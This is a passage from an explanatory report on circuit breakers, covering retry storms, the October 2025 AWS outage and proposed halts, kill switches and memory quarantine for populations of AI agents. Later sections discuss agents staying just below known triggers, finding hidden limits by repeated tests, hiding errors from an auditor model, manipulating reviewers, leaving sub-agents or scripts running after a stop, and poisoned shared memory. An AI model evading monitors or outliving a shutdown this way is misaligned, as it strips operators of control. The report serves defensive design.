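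Other features of markets are harder to copy. Every exchange can watch the same stock index and respond to the same 7 per cent fall. There is no equivalent measure for agents that share files and messages, so an operator has to combine several signals, such as writes per hour and failed tasks, and any combination will miss some runaway behaviour.

Markets also run on a common clock, so software can compare prices every second and stop the next trade. An agent's step may last an hour, and a halt partway through may leave a job half done. If the agent has already sent an email or paid a supplier, stopping its next write to the shared store won't undo that, and the store's owner can't cancel the email or payment the way exchanges cancelled the penny trades.

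Finally, exchanges have agreed in advance to halt together, and regulators can enforce that agreement. A company that owns all its agents has similar authority over them, which Reid and colleagues call "unilateral reach". When agents belong to many organisations, proposals to copy market halts depend on someone having the power to impose a halt.

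## Retry storms and circuit breakers in cloud software

A stock-market halt depends on an authority that every exchange obeys. Cloud software uses a kind of circuit breaker that needs no such authority, because each program that calls a service over a network can have its own breaker.

Network calls often fail for reasons that pass quickly, so a program that gets no answer within a set time (the timeout) typically tries again. Retrying helps when the fault is brief and random. But if a service fails because it has too much work, every retry adds more. Engineers call the result a retry storm.

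### How a one-second fault outlives its cause

Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and receives 800. Callers wait one second for an answer and retry up to three times. The service takes requests in order of arrival and gets no signal when a caller gives up, so it also processes requests whose callers have stopped waiting. A fault then halves its capacity for one second.

| Second | Capacity | Attempts sent | Abandoned attempts processed | Answered in time | Left in the queue |
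| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fault) | 500 | 800 | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 300 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1,761 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,761 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 0 | 7,390 |

(The last two rows assume that first attempts and retries are equally likely to fail.)

The fault is over by second 2, but from second 5 on, no caller gets an answer in time. The service is busy processing requests that callers have abandoned, and callers send each of the 800 new requests four times.

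Each request left in the queue creates two pieces of work for the service in the next second, the abandoned attempt and its retry. The service can handle 200 more requests a second than it normally gets, so until callers start to give up, a backlog of b becomes 2b − 200 a second later. It grows if b is above 200 and shrinks if b is below. A milder fault that cut capacity to 700 requests a second would leave a backlog of 100, which would be gone a second later. Without retries, the backlog would become b − 200, so even the 300 requests in the table would clear within two seconds. The same is true if callers retry but the service discards abandoned requests.

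*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave this kind of breakdown its name. In a metastable failure, a trigger overloads the system, and a feedback loop keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), thinks the paper is important but overstates its novelty, because people in control engineering and health care have long known about such failures.

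Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, give a formula for the load at which a service always recovers once the trigger is removed. If a feedback loop can multiply the load by at most w, that load is anything below

capacity / w

(A loop that also reduces capacity adds a second factor to the denominator.) With three retries, w is 4, so the service in the example is safe only below 250 new requests a second, a quarter of its capacity. Few operators would pay for that many idle machines, so most run their systems in what Huang and colleagues call a vulnerable state.

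The formula also shows why a modest cut in traffic may not end a storm. If the operator in the example admitted only 300 of the 800 new requests each second, callers would still send 1,200 attempts a second. At 240 new requests, they would send 960 attempts, and the queue would shrink by only 40 a second. A backlog of 7,390 would then take more than three minutes to clear, while restarting the service would clear it at once.

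To test how sharp the boundary is, Huang and colleagues ran a MongoDB database on three servers, with callers that waited three seconds and retried up to four times. The researchers briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

| Normal load, requests per second | Processing power removed | Duration | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6,200 | 78% | 10 seconds | Recovered |
| 6,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Did not recover |
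| 6,200 | 80% | 9 seconds | Recovered |
| 4,200 | 80% | 10 seconds | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempts rose to about 20,000 a second while successful requests fell to about 600, and the database had not recovered when the run ended after 500 seconds. A slightly milder fault, or one a second shorter, would have left no lasting damage, and a team that tested only that fault could easily have concluded that its retry policy was safe. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using queueing models and simulations to find the dangerous conditions before they occur in a running service.

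Huang and colleagues also read hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 apparent metastable failures. Retries sustained 11 of them. The 21 failures included four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade and an IBM outage that lasted more than three days. The sample is small and limited to outages severe enough for a public report. Many of the reports lacked detail, and the researchers had to use judgement in classifying the failures.

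### Closed, open and half-open

A software circuit breaker is code that sits between a caller and a service. Its "closed" and "open" states are named after those of an electrical circuit, which carries current only when closed.

- **Closed:** Calls go through. The breaker records which recent calls failed and opens when their share reaches a threshold.
- **Open:** The breaker rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service, until a waiting time has passed.
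- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a few trial calls through. If too many fail, it opens again. Otherwise it closes.

The *CircuitBreaker* in Resilience4j, a Java library, opens by default when at least 50 per cent of the last 100 calls have failed. After 60 seconds it enters a half-open state, in which it allows ten trial calls. Developers can also set it to open when too many calls are slow. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* describes a stricter half-open state, in which a single failure reopens the breaker and only a run of successes closes it.

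The following trace uses smaller numbers, with a window of ten calls, a threshold of 50 per cent, a wait of 30 seconds and three trial calls. A program makes one call a second, and its last ten calls have succeeded when the service breaks down.

| Time | State | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:01 to 0:04 | Closed | Four calls fail, so the failure rate is 40% |
| 0:05 | Closed, then open | A fifth call fails and the rate reaches 50% |
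| 0:06 to 0:34 | Open | The breaker rejects 29 calls |
| 0:35 to 0:37 | Half-open, then open | One trial call succeeds and two fail |
| 0:38 to 1:06 | Open | The breaker rejects another 29 calls |
| 1:07 to 1:09 | Half-open, then closed | All three trial calls succeed |

The program made 69 calls in this time, and the service received 11 of them. In the earlier retry storm example, half of all attempts fail in second 3. If every caller's breaker opened then, the service would clear its backlog of 600 in under a second. When the callers come back, the half-open state limits them to a few trial calls, which are much less likely than the full traffic to overload the service again.

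That recovery has a drawback, since with a 30-second wait, callers would go without the service for about 29 seconds longer than necessary. The program also needs a way to handle rejected calls. Nygard's *Failure Comes in Flavors* advises designers to let a program continue with reduced features and to queue critical work for later. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommends letting administrators open or close the breaker by hand.

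### The AWS outage of October 2025

Many of these problems occurred together on October 19 and 20, 2025, when a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted its cloud services for more than 14 hours. The disruption began with two automated processes that wrote to the same network records. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives a detailed account, but it is not an independent one.

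DynamoDB is an AWS database on which many other services rely. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates a service's name into network addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes plans that list which addresses each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect independently, so that one can carry on if another fails. Shortly before midnight, two of the Enactors got in each other's way:

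1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it to one name after another. Unusual delays slowed it down.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of these and quickly applied it to every name.
3. The second Enactor then started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
4. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and wrote its old plan over the new one.
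5. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now in force. That removed every address for the name.

Like the two booksellers' pricing programs, each Enactor followed a rule that seemed reasonable by itself. The first Enactor checked only at the start that its plan was newer, and by step 4 that check was out of date. Repeating the check as part of each write would have prevented the overwrite. An AI agent that reads a shared file, works for an hour and then replaces the file could overwrite newer changes in the same way.

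The empty record also blocked the Enactors from applying further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but much of the disruption came later.

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, uses a program called DropletWorkflow Manager to keep a lease on each physical machine. It can't start new virtual servers on a machine without a valid lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had been running out for more than two and a half hours when DynamoDB returned. The manager then tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure, since the database was working again. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart some of the manager's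 machines, which emptied their queues. All leases were back by 5:28.

The backlog then reached the system that connects new virtual servers to the network, so servers started but had no working connection for some time. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, run automatic health checks and remove any server that fails. They began checking new servers before the connections were ready, so servers failed one check and passed the next, and the load balancers kept removing and restoring them. This extra activity slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of working machines out of service.

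Engineers got through the recovery largely by limiting or switching off automatic functions.

| Pacific time | What engineers limited or switched off | When it returned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4:14 a.m. | Incoming work for EC2 | Limits eased from 11:23 a.m., normal by 1:50 p.m. |
| 6:45 a.m. | Growth in the queue of replacement jobs for Redshift, a data-analysis service | Queue began to shrink at 2:46 p.m. |
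| After 7:04 a.m. | Background tasks in Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand | Limits eased after 11:27 a.m., backlog gone by 2:15 p.m. |
| 9:36 a.m. | The load balancers' automatic removal of capacity | 2:09 p.m. |
| After the outage | The DNS Planner and Enactors, worldwide | AWS planned to fix the fault first |

Like a circuit breaker, the load balancers' removal rule acts automatically when health checks fail. During the outage it made matters worse by reacting to a bad measurement, and switching it off resolved the connection errors. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove. Designers of other circuit breakers could set a similar limit on how much a breaker can shut off.

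### When only part of a service fails

*Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that a circuit breaker can turn a partial failure into a total one. Its example is a database that splits its records by name across three sets of servers: A to H, I to R, and S to Z. Sign-ups for a conference for people named Aaron overload the first set, while the other two work normally.

Suppose 60 per cent of calls go to the overloaded set and all of them fail. A breaker with a 50 per cent threshold opens and rejects every call, including the other 40 per cent, so Jane and Tracy lose a service that was working for them. If the overloaded set receives only 40 per cent of calls, the breaker stays closed and callers keep overloading that set. No threshold is right because the breaker combines what are really three services into one failure rate.

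Giving each partition its own breaker works well if callers can tell which partition a request will reach, but Brooker points out that they usually can't, and mostly shouldn't have to. The database operator could later divide the names among partitions differently.

A retry budget limits retries but lets every first attempt through, so it never cuts a caller off. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, describes one in which each successful call gives the caller a tenth of a token and each retry uses a whole token. When failures are rare, the caller can retry as often as usual. When failures are common, the caller soon runs out of tokens, and retries then add at most about 10 per cent to the load. In the formula from Huang and colleagues, w falls from 4 to 1.1 and the safe load rises from 250 to about 909 requests a second. The service receiving 800 requests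 a second would therefore always recover once callers had used up their saved tokens.

Brooker simulated this budget alongside a breaker that blocks only retries, with 100 callers that each kept their own records. The breakers tripped at around half the intended failure rate, because a caller that sees few calls can easily misjudge the rate. For example, if 30 per cent of all calls fail, a caller that looks at its last ten will see five or more failures about 15 per cent of the time. When Brooker divided the same traffic among 1,000 callers, the breakers tripped even earlier, while the budgets, which started full, hardly restricted retries. Sharing records between callers would help but would make the system more complex. Brooker fixed the service's failure rate, so the simulation didn't test whether either method can end a storm.

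The overloaded service can also protect itself by load shedding, or rejecting some requests as soon as they arrive so that it can answer the rest in time. In the conference example, the servers for A to H would turn away some of the Aarons and the other servers would carry on as usual. Operators used some form of load shedding in more than half of the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected. It is hard to know how much load to shed. At Twitter, engineers cut an overloaded service's load to more than 20 per cent below its level before the trouble, but its success rate kept falling. The rate stopped falling only after they had shed enough load, and it stayed below target until they restarted the service. The choice of requests also matters. AWS delayed Lambda's background tasks to make room for calls that needed a quick answer.

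Separate resource pools limit the damage from a failure without having to detect it. Nygard calls them bulkheads, after the walls that divide a ship's hull into watertight compartments. If a program has 100 worker threads and reserves 20 for calls to one database, a frozen database can tie up only those 20. However, reserved workers may be idle while other parts of the program need more.

These remedies can be combined, and a breaker is still useful where a service fails as a whole. It may also work better in a central program than in each caller. Slack, for example, put its breakers in Checkpoint, the program that coordinates its software tests and releases. The breakers delay or reject work that other internal systems can't handle.

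### What changes when the callers are AI agents

Agents depend on model providers and online tools, so they can cause ordinary retry storms. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes one that occurred while engineers were testing how to move conversations from a failed model provider to a backup. Requests that exceeded the backup's rate limit all waited exactly two seconds, then retried at the same time. The software that forwarded the requests crashed, and the backup became unusable.

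*FailureAtlas* (2026) includes a simulation of this failure with 100 requests and a backup that accepts 15 a minute. If 85 rejected requests return every two seconds, they produce 2,550 attempts a minute for 15 places. Both works recommend exponential backoff with jitter, in which a caller waits longer after each failure (for example, two seconds, then four, then eight) plus a random amount, so that callers don't return together. This spreads out the attempts but doesn't add capacity, so the backup would still need more than six minutes to accept 100 requests. *FailureAtlas* also recommends a circuit breaker shared by all callers. Its simulation reproduces the storm but doesn't show how well a breaker would solve it.

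A shared breaker seems sensible for agents. With its default settings, Resilience4j's breaker can't trip until it has recorded 100 calls. If 50 agents each had their own breaker and each called a broken tool 20 times, the tool would receive 1,000 failing calls and no breaker would trip. A single breaker shared by all the agents would trip after 100.

Agents may also decide whether to retry, and their decisions can depend on irrelevant wording. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents simulated software tasks in which a tool call timed out. The agents could safely repeat the call if they reused its idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. The tool's rules were the same in every version, but the prompt also mentioned an extra key. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was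 labelled "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two other models in the GPT-5.6 family, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time, so this weakness may be confined to some models. Still, it is a good reason to put retry limits and keys in ordinary code where possible.

A conventional program retries by sending the same request again, but an agent that retries usually still has the failed attempt in its context. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) models how the failed attempt contaminates later ones and derives that clearing the context first reduces the number of attempts needed. However, Chen and colleagues' experiments with deleted records showed that an agent often repeats a call it can no longer see. It is probably best to remove the failed reasoning but keep a short note of which calls the agent made.

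The greatest difference is in what a breaker counts as a failure. A standard breaker responds to errors and delays, but every call in an agent cascade can succeed. When the agents in the AI Village saved notes about a contact list that didn't exist, the notes were saved without error. When OpenAI's agents built their message board, the package repository accepted the folders that carried the messages. A breaker on either store would have recorded a failure rate near zero and stayed closed.

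Conventional software can have this problem too. During the AWS outage, customers couldn't open support cases because a system that held account information was returning invalid responses. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass that system if its responses were unsuccessful, but the invalid responses still arrived, so the bypass never activated and the Support Center locked out legitimate users. Checking the content of the responses might have caught this, since valid account data has a known format. A false note in an agent's memory is usually valid text, so a breaker for agents also has to measure their behaviour, such as how many of them start writing to the same file within an hour.

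## Circuit-breaker designs for populations of AI agents

Several groups have proposed circuit breakers that respond to agents' behavior instead of error counts. Most of these designs have never run on real agents.

### Proposals from researchers and industry

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, argue that artificial general intelligence may first emerge from many cooperating agents and not from one powerful system. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, want such agents to do business in controlled markets, separate from the open internet and from real financial systems. These markets would have a tiered circuit breaker:

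1. Software monitors signs of trouble, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools.
2. When a signal crosses its threshold, the software can respond locally, by raising the cost of transactions or limiting how often particular agents can call a service.
3. In the most serious cases, it pauses all non-essential activity.
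4. Every halt sends the anomaly for analysis. Full operation resumes only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

US stock markets reopen 15 minutes after a halt, whether or not anyone understands why prices fell. Waiting for a diagnosis before reopening makes another fall less likely, but it could keep a market closed for days if nobody can explain what triggered the halt. The proposal doesn't specify the thresholds.

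Tomašev and colleagues also suggest charging agents to write to a shared database, with a higher fee for text that closely resembles existing entries. An agent whose text was 95 per cent redundant would pay a lot. The fee would discourage agents from repeating each other's claims, but also from independently confirming true ones. The researchers accept that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

Reid and colleagues propose breakers at two levels. A company can cap the rate of actions, total budget and number of tool calls for each of its agents, or for each team under one coordinating agent. These caps don't limit the agents' combined activity, so a platform that hosts many companies' agents would also monitor the whole population. If thousands of shopping agents switched suppliers at once, for example, the platform would respond with rate limits or a pause. Reid and colleagues also recommend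 a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, which slows a feedback loop even if nobody has detected it.

Cascading failures also have an entry in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks. Tenable (2025), a security company, summarises the entry as a single error or false signal that spreads through linked agents and grows more damaging. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists ways to contain such failures, including isolation between agents, credentials that expire quickly, tamper-evident logs and a circuit breaker between the agent that plans and the agent that executes. A breaker makes sense there because a faulty plan has not yet been carried out. However, PointGuard AI sells these breakers, and its list contains recommendations rather than test results.

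*MI9* (2025) describes a framework with four levels of containment. The framework compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for its current goal, so that a change of task doesn't look like a malfunction. The paper compares the features of this framework with those of others, but not how well the features work. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, still list interrupt signals, system-wide monitoring and rollback for agents among the open research problems.

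### What people have built and tested

The most thorough test so far, in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), is of software that keeps a fault from spreading after something else has detected it. The software arranges agents in a tree, where each agent has narrower permissions than the one above it, and keeps a permanent record of which agents used each agent's output. After an alert, it follows this record forward to isolate affected agents and their pending actions, and backward to narrow down the cause.

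Suppose one agent in a house misreads the temperature, another uses its reading to plan the heating, and a third adjusts the blinds using a light sensor. Airlock would stop the first two agents and cancel the wrong order to the boiler, which would remain in place if only the first agent were stopped. It would leave the third agent running because the blinds don't depend on the temperature reading.

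Zhan and colleagues report 1,832 runs on a testbed, 161 in a physical smart home and 24,266 simulation records. On the main testbed and in the smart home, the software blocked every faulty action after an alert. This is a strong result for containment, but it doesn't measure how quickly the alert comes or how much damage occurs before it. The method also needs a complete record of who used what. OpenAI's agents, which exchanged messages through folder names in a package repository, would have left few links there unless the software had also covered the repository.

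In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tried a much simpler method on a simulated agent. Before every step, the agent's program checks a stop flag stored where the agent can't change it. The first version also limits the agent to 50 steps. It mistakenly lets the agent continue if the flag is missing, although the post recommends that controls stop the agent when they fail. The flag also can't interrupt a step that lasts an hour, because the program checks it only between steps.

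### One design for a shared store

None of these sources works through a breaker for a shared store with actual numbers. The following hypothetical design does.

A hosting company runs 10,000 teams of 50 agents, and each team shares one folder. Every minute, software counts how many different agents tried to write to each folder. It tells agents apart by an ID that each run receives and can't change. In a typical team, the count averages 4, with a standard deviation of 2.

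A simple rule might trip when the count exceeds 10 in any minute. That rule misses a rise to 8 or 9 that lasts for hours. A cumulative-sum detector adds up small excesses instead:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the count in minute t, and k is an allowance slightly above the normal average. To detect a lasting rise from 4 to 6, the company sets k at 5, halfway between them. Counts above 5 raise the sum, and counts below 5 lower it to a minimum of zero. The breaker trips when the sum exceeds a threshold h, in this case 19.3.

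| Minute | Agents writing | Count minus 5 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 8 | 10 | 5 | 16 |
| 9 | 9 | 4 | 20 (trips) |

No count exceeded 10, so the simple rule would not have tripped. The sum also shows roughly when the trouble began, because it was last zero in minute 3. Entries from minute 4 onwards are therefore the first to quarantine.

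A busy morning could produce the same counts, so the breaker needs a second signal, such as the number of tasks the team has finished. If finished tasks rise along with writes, the breaker sends a notice but doesn't trip. If only writes rise, it responds in stages.

| Condition | Action | Resumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum above 14.7 | Each agent may write once every five minutes | Automatic, when the sum returns to zero |
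| Sum above 19.3 | The folder refuses all writes, and recent entries become unreadable | After someone finds the cause and checks the entries |
| Agents keep trying to write elsewhere, or take harmful actions outside the folder | A person stops the team and its sub-agents | After a trial with five agents |

The software has to count refused attempts as well as successful writes. Otherwise the limit in the first row would lower the count and keep the breaker from reaching the second row.

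### False alarms and delay

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays the response to a real cascade. For this design, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both. If b is the threshold in standard deviations plus 1.166, then

average minutes between false alarms for one team ≈ 2 × (e^b − b − 1)

average minutes to detect a rise from 4 to 6 ≈ 2 × (b − 1)

| Checks per false alarm | Threshold | False alarms a day, 10,000 teams | Minutes to detect the rise |
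| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 14,400 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 14.7 | 1,440 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 19.3 | 144 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.9 | 14 | 24 |

With one check a minute and one false alarm per 100,000 checks, a single team would see a false alarm about every 69 days. At the same rate, 10,000 teams would need 14.4 million checks a day, which would produce 144 false alarms. If a person took ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would take 24 hours of work every day.

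Cutting false alarms to a tenth adds only about 4.6 minutes of delay, so a high threshold looks like a bargain. Whether it is one depends on how fast the cascade grows. Activity that doubles every ten minutes grows by a factor of 2^(t/10) in t minutes. An extra 4.6 minutes therefore allows about 38 per cent more activity. If detection takes 20 minutes and a person needs another 20 to respond, activity grows sixteenfold in those 40 minutes. OpenAI's two half-hour targets, one for notifying staff and one for their decision, would allow it to grow 64-fold if the staff needed all of both. (A cascade that keeps doubling would trip the detector sooner than the steady rise in the table.)

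The table understates false alarms. Its figures are accurate only if counts follow a bell curve and each minute is independent of the last, but real agents follow work schedules and start in batches. An operator should set the threshold by running the detector on several weeks of ordinary records.

The disruption from a false alarm also depends heavily on what the breaker does. If each of the 144 alarms freezes one team's folder for five minutes, the company loses 720 of its 14.4 million folder-minutes a day, or 0.005 per cent. If each alarm froze the whole platform for five minutes, it would be closed for up to 12 hours a day. The same detector can therefore be harmless or unusable depending on how widely its alarms apply, which is the best argument for tiered responses.

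### What each kind of stop leaves running

| Action | What it stops | What continues | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Throttling writes | Part of the growth | Agents' other work, and the effect of entries already there | May only slow the cascade |
| Freezing writes to the store | All new entries | Reading of old entries, emails, payments and other channels | Healthy agents can't save their work |
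| Stopping agents | Those agents' next steps | Sub-agents, background programs and stored entries | Leaves jobs half done |
| Stopping agents and sub-agents | The whole tree of agents | Background programs and stored entries | Needs a record of which agent started which |

Throttling can mean delaying writes or refusing them. Delayed writes still arrive, so each one triggers as many further actions as before and the reproduction number doesn't change. If the delay makes every generation take four times as long, activity that doubled every 10 minutes will double every 40, which gives people more time to respond. Refusing writes lowers the reproduction number and can end the chain, provided agents don't try again.

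Freezing a store doesn't stop agents that have already read a false entry from acting on it or writing to other stores. *CASPIAN* (2026) criticises existing work for examining individual messages or a fixed map of the agents instead of how a cascade moves between channels while it runs. An operator who can't freeze every store should therefore at least count the agents' activity in the unfrozen ones.

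Operators can easily forget about sub-agents when they stop an agent. Suppose an agent starts three sub-agents and each of those starts three more. If the operator stops only the first agent, the other 12 keep running unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which each agent's software passes the stop signal to every agent that agent has started. The operator should block new starts before sending the signal, or a sub-agent that hasn't yet received it could start a replacement.

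In case the signal fails, Reid and colleagues would also limit agents' lifespans and cap the number of sub-agents. The lifespan limit works best if all agents renew their permission to run with one central program. If they renew every five minutes, all 12 sub-agents would stop within five minutes of the program refusing to renew. If each agent renewed with its own parent instead, the lowest level could run for up to ten minutes, because its parents might run for five minutes before stopping.

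Even this misses ordinary background programs, such as the two shell scripts Ash left running. Tomašev and colleagues want the software to track every process an agent has started or delegated, and to provide a safe way to resume if the interruption was unwarranted.

### Why a restart can bring the cascade back

Restarting agents clears what they were working on but not what they saved. Suppose a cascade with a reproduction number of 1.2 has left 12 false notes in a folder. A chain that starts from a single note dies out on its own about 69 per cent of the time. If each of the 12 notes can start its own chain after the restart, the chance that all of them die out is only 0.69^12, or about 1 per cent. The errors are therefore much more likely to keep spreading after the restart than they were when the first false note appeared.

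*AgentCanary* (2026) found that malicious text planted in persistent memory affected most of the models it tested, including in later sessions, apparently because agents trusted whatever they retrieved. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, concludes that checking every agent before a restart is not enough when the shared memory carries the fault.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) provides the clearest evidence for quarantine. Three agents shared a store that still contained a revoked policy. One agent made a decision and recorded it, and a reviewer asked separately what the policy required. In 810 runs with nine models, each of the three agents took the unsafe action about 44 per cent of the time. In another 810 runs, software removed revoked records from every agent's search results, and no agent took the unsafe action.

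Preventing the first agent from recording its decision reduced the average number of agents that acted unsafely only from 1.32 to 1.23, so most of the harm came from the revoked policy itself. Marking an entry as revoked is useless if searches still return it. But the experiment started with a record already identified as revoked, and after a cascade the hard part is finding all the entries to mark.

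If the operator finds 11 of the 12 false notes, the last one still has about a 31 per cent chance of starting a chain that doesn't die out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining entries and recording their lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to find copies and summaries. According to the survey, a repair can cover only the descendants somebody has discovered.

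Removing false entries often damages good ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) poisoned agents' memories and then tested selective repair. The repair removed the false memory and kept the good ones in 56.1 per cent of cases where the poisoning had worked. Repairs failed more often because they lost good memories than because they left the false one in place.

*memorywire* (2026) combines these aims in one score:

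score = harmonic mean of (share of false entries removed, share of usefulness kept) × resistance to re-emergence

A repair that removes 90 per cent of the false entries, keeps 60 per cent of the usefulness and has a resistance of 0.95 scores 0.72 × 0.95 = 0.68. Doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because plausible false statements don't look like attacks. Repair based on provenance worked best, but the same team produced the test and the software.

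Selective repair also becomes unreliable when too many memories are poisoned. *MemAudit* (2026) looked for memories that stood out from the rest of the store. When up to 20 per cent of memories were poisoned, attacks no longer succeeded after the repair. At 25 per cent, they succeeded 40 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on the model, because the poisoned memories no longer looked unusual. At that point, rolling back the whole store may be better. The limit would probably differ in other stores, but the pattern is a good reason to act early.

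*Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) explains that rolling back a database doesn't remove a false belief from a running agent's context. The operator therefore also has to stop the agents and discard their contexts. The restored database can also fail to match the outside world, since it may have no record of a flight that an agent booked after the backup was made. Xie and colleagues cite a case in which agents' parallel bookings conflicted after a flight cancellation because the agents' system had neither rollback nor a check on its overall state.

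A safer restart would go in this order:

1. Freeze writes and save a copy of the store as evidence.
2. Quarantine the suspect entries and everything that relied on them, or roll back the store if there are too many.
3. Stop the agents that read these entries, along with their sub-agents, and discard their contexts.
4. Compare the store with outside records such as bookings and payments.
5. Change whatever let the cascade grow, then restart a few agents and watch them before restarting the rest.

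### Hidden or published triggers

Tomašev and colleagues, like Reid and colleagues, want to hide the exact triggers from agents. Agents that know a breaker trips at 100 writes an hour can stay at 99. The cumulative-sum detector has the same weakness, because agents that kept their count at exactly 5 a minute would never raise the sum. Hiding the triggers also weakens the magnet effect.

Users have good reasons to want published rules. A company whose agents process thousands of invoices on the last day of the month needs to know whether that volume will trip the breaker. Published rules also let users challenge a halt that was mistaken or favoured a competitor.

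Agents may also discover a hidden limit. If it is a whole number between 1 and 1,000 writes an hour, agents that halve the range with each test can find it in ten tests. Secrecy can even give agents a goal, as happened when OpenAI's agents did not know how a scorer worked. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents an auditor model that decides after every step whether to continue or raise an alarm, and warns that agents could learn to hide errors from such a model. It recommends retraining the auditor as the agents change and combining it with other evidence, such as provenance logs.

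An operator could address much of both arguments by publishing a safe level and hiding the trigger above it. For example, it could promise that the breaker never trips below 60 writes an hour, then draw the actual limit at random between 60 and 120 every hour. An agent writing 90 times an hour would have a 50 per cent chance of tripping it in any one hour and a 94 per cent chance within four hours. The company with the invoices could spread its work out or ask for a higher limit in advance. The operator should also publish what happens after a trip, how work resumes and how to appeal, because none of this helps agents evade detection.

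### Automatic halts and human decisions

Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people can approve every important action, because capable agents could overwhelm or manipulate them. They suggest that some automated systems may need permission to interrupt agents faster than a person could. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who see too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's load and inserting known errors to measure how many they catch.

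Automatic halts are sometimes wrong too, as when AWS's load balancers removed working machines. A halt in the middle of a payment or a medical order can do more harm than the fault that triggered it. Reid and colleagues therefore want reviewers to have real authority to pause work, revoke access to tools and roll back actions.

Simple arithmetic can help divide the work. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the harm that an immediate halt prevents compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of a mistaken halt. An automatic halt is worthwhile if

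p × L > (1 − p) × C

With one real cascade a day among the 144 false alarms, p is 1/145, so L must exceed 144 times C. Freezing one folder for five minutes might cost $10, so the halt is worthwhile if waiting would cost more than $1,440. Closing the whole platform might cost $100,000, so waiting would have to cost more than $14.4 million to justify it. For most platforms, this suggests freezing single folders automatically and leaving the largest halts to a person, unless several independent signals trip together and make p much higher.

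The rule also needs to specify what happens when nobody answers a request to approve a halt. If activity can double every ten minutes, waiting overnight for approval is effectively a decision not to halt.

### Authority to halt other organisations' agents

A company can stop its own agents, and the owner of a data store can block agents from accessing it, but neither can stop agents that other companies run elsewhere. For example, Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running.

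If the organisations share a platform, they can agree on rules before they join. Reid and colleagues give the example of a marketplace that automatically suspends sellers' agents when their prices rise together in a suspicious pattern. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have an identity traceable to a verified legal owner, and would give several independent bodies the power to intervene. They also warn that whoever takes control of this central system, whether people or a group of agents, could disable it or use it as a weapon.

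No such agreement exists on the open internet. Reid and colleagues point out that when a failure spreads through model registries, identity services and marketplaces, no single operator can halt it. Registries with different owners would have to coordinate a rollback. Computer emergency response teams already coordinate similarly after conventional cyberattacks, but no standards body has brought the operators of agent platforms together. It is also unclear what legal protection an operator would have if its halt interrupted other companies' legitimate business.

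The European Union's AI Act provides only part of an answer. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

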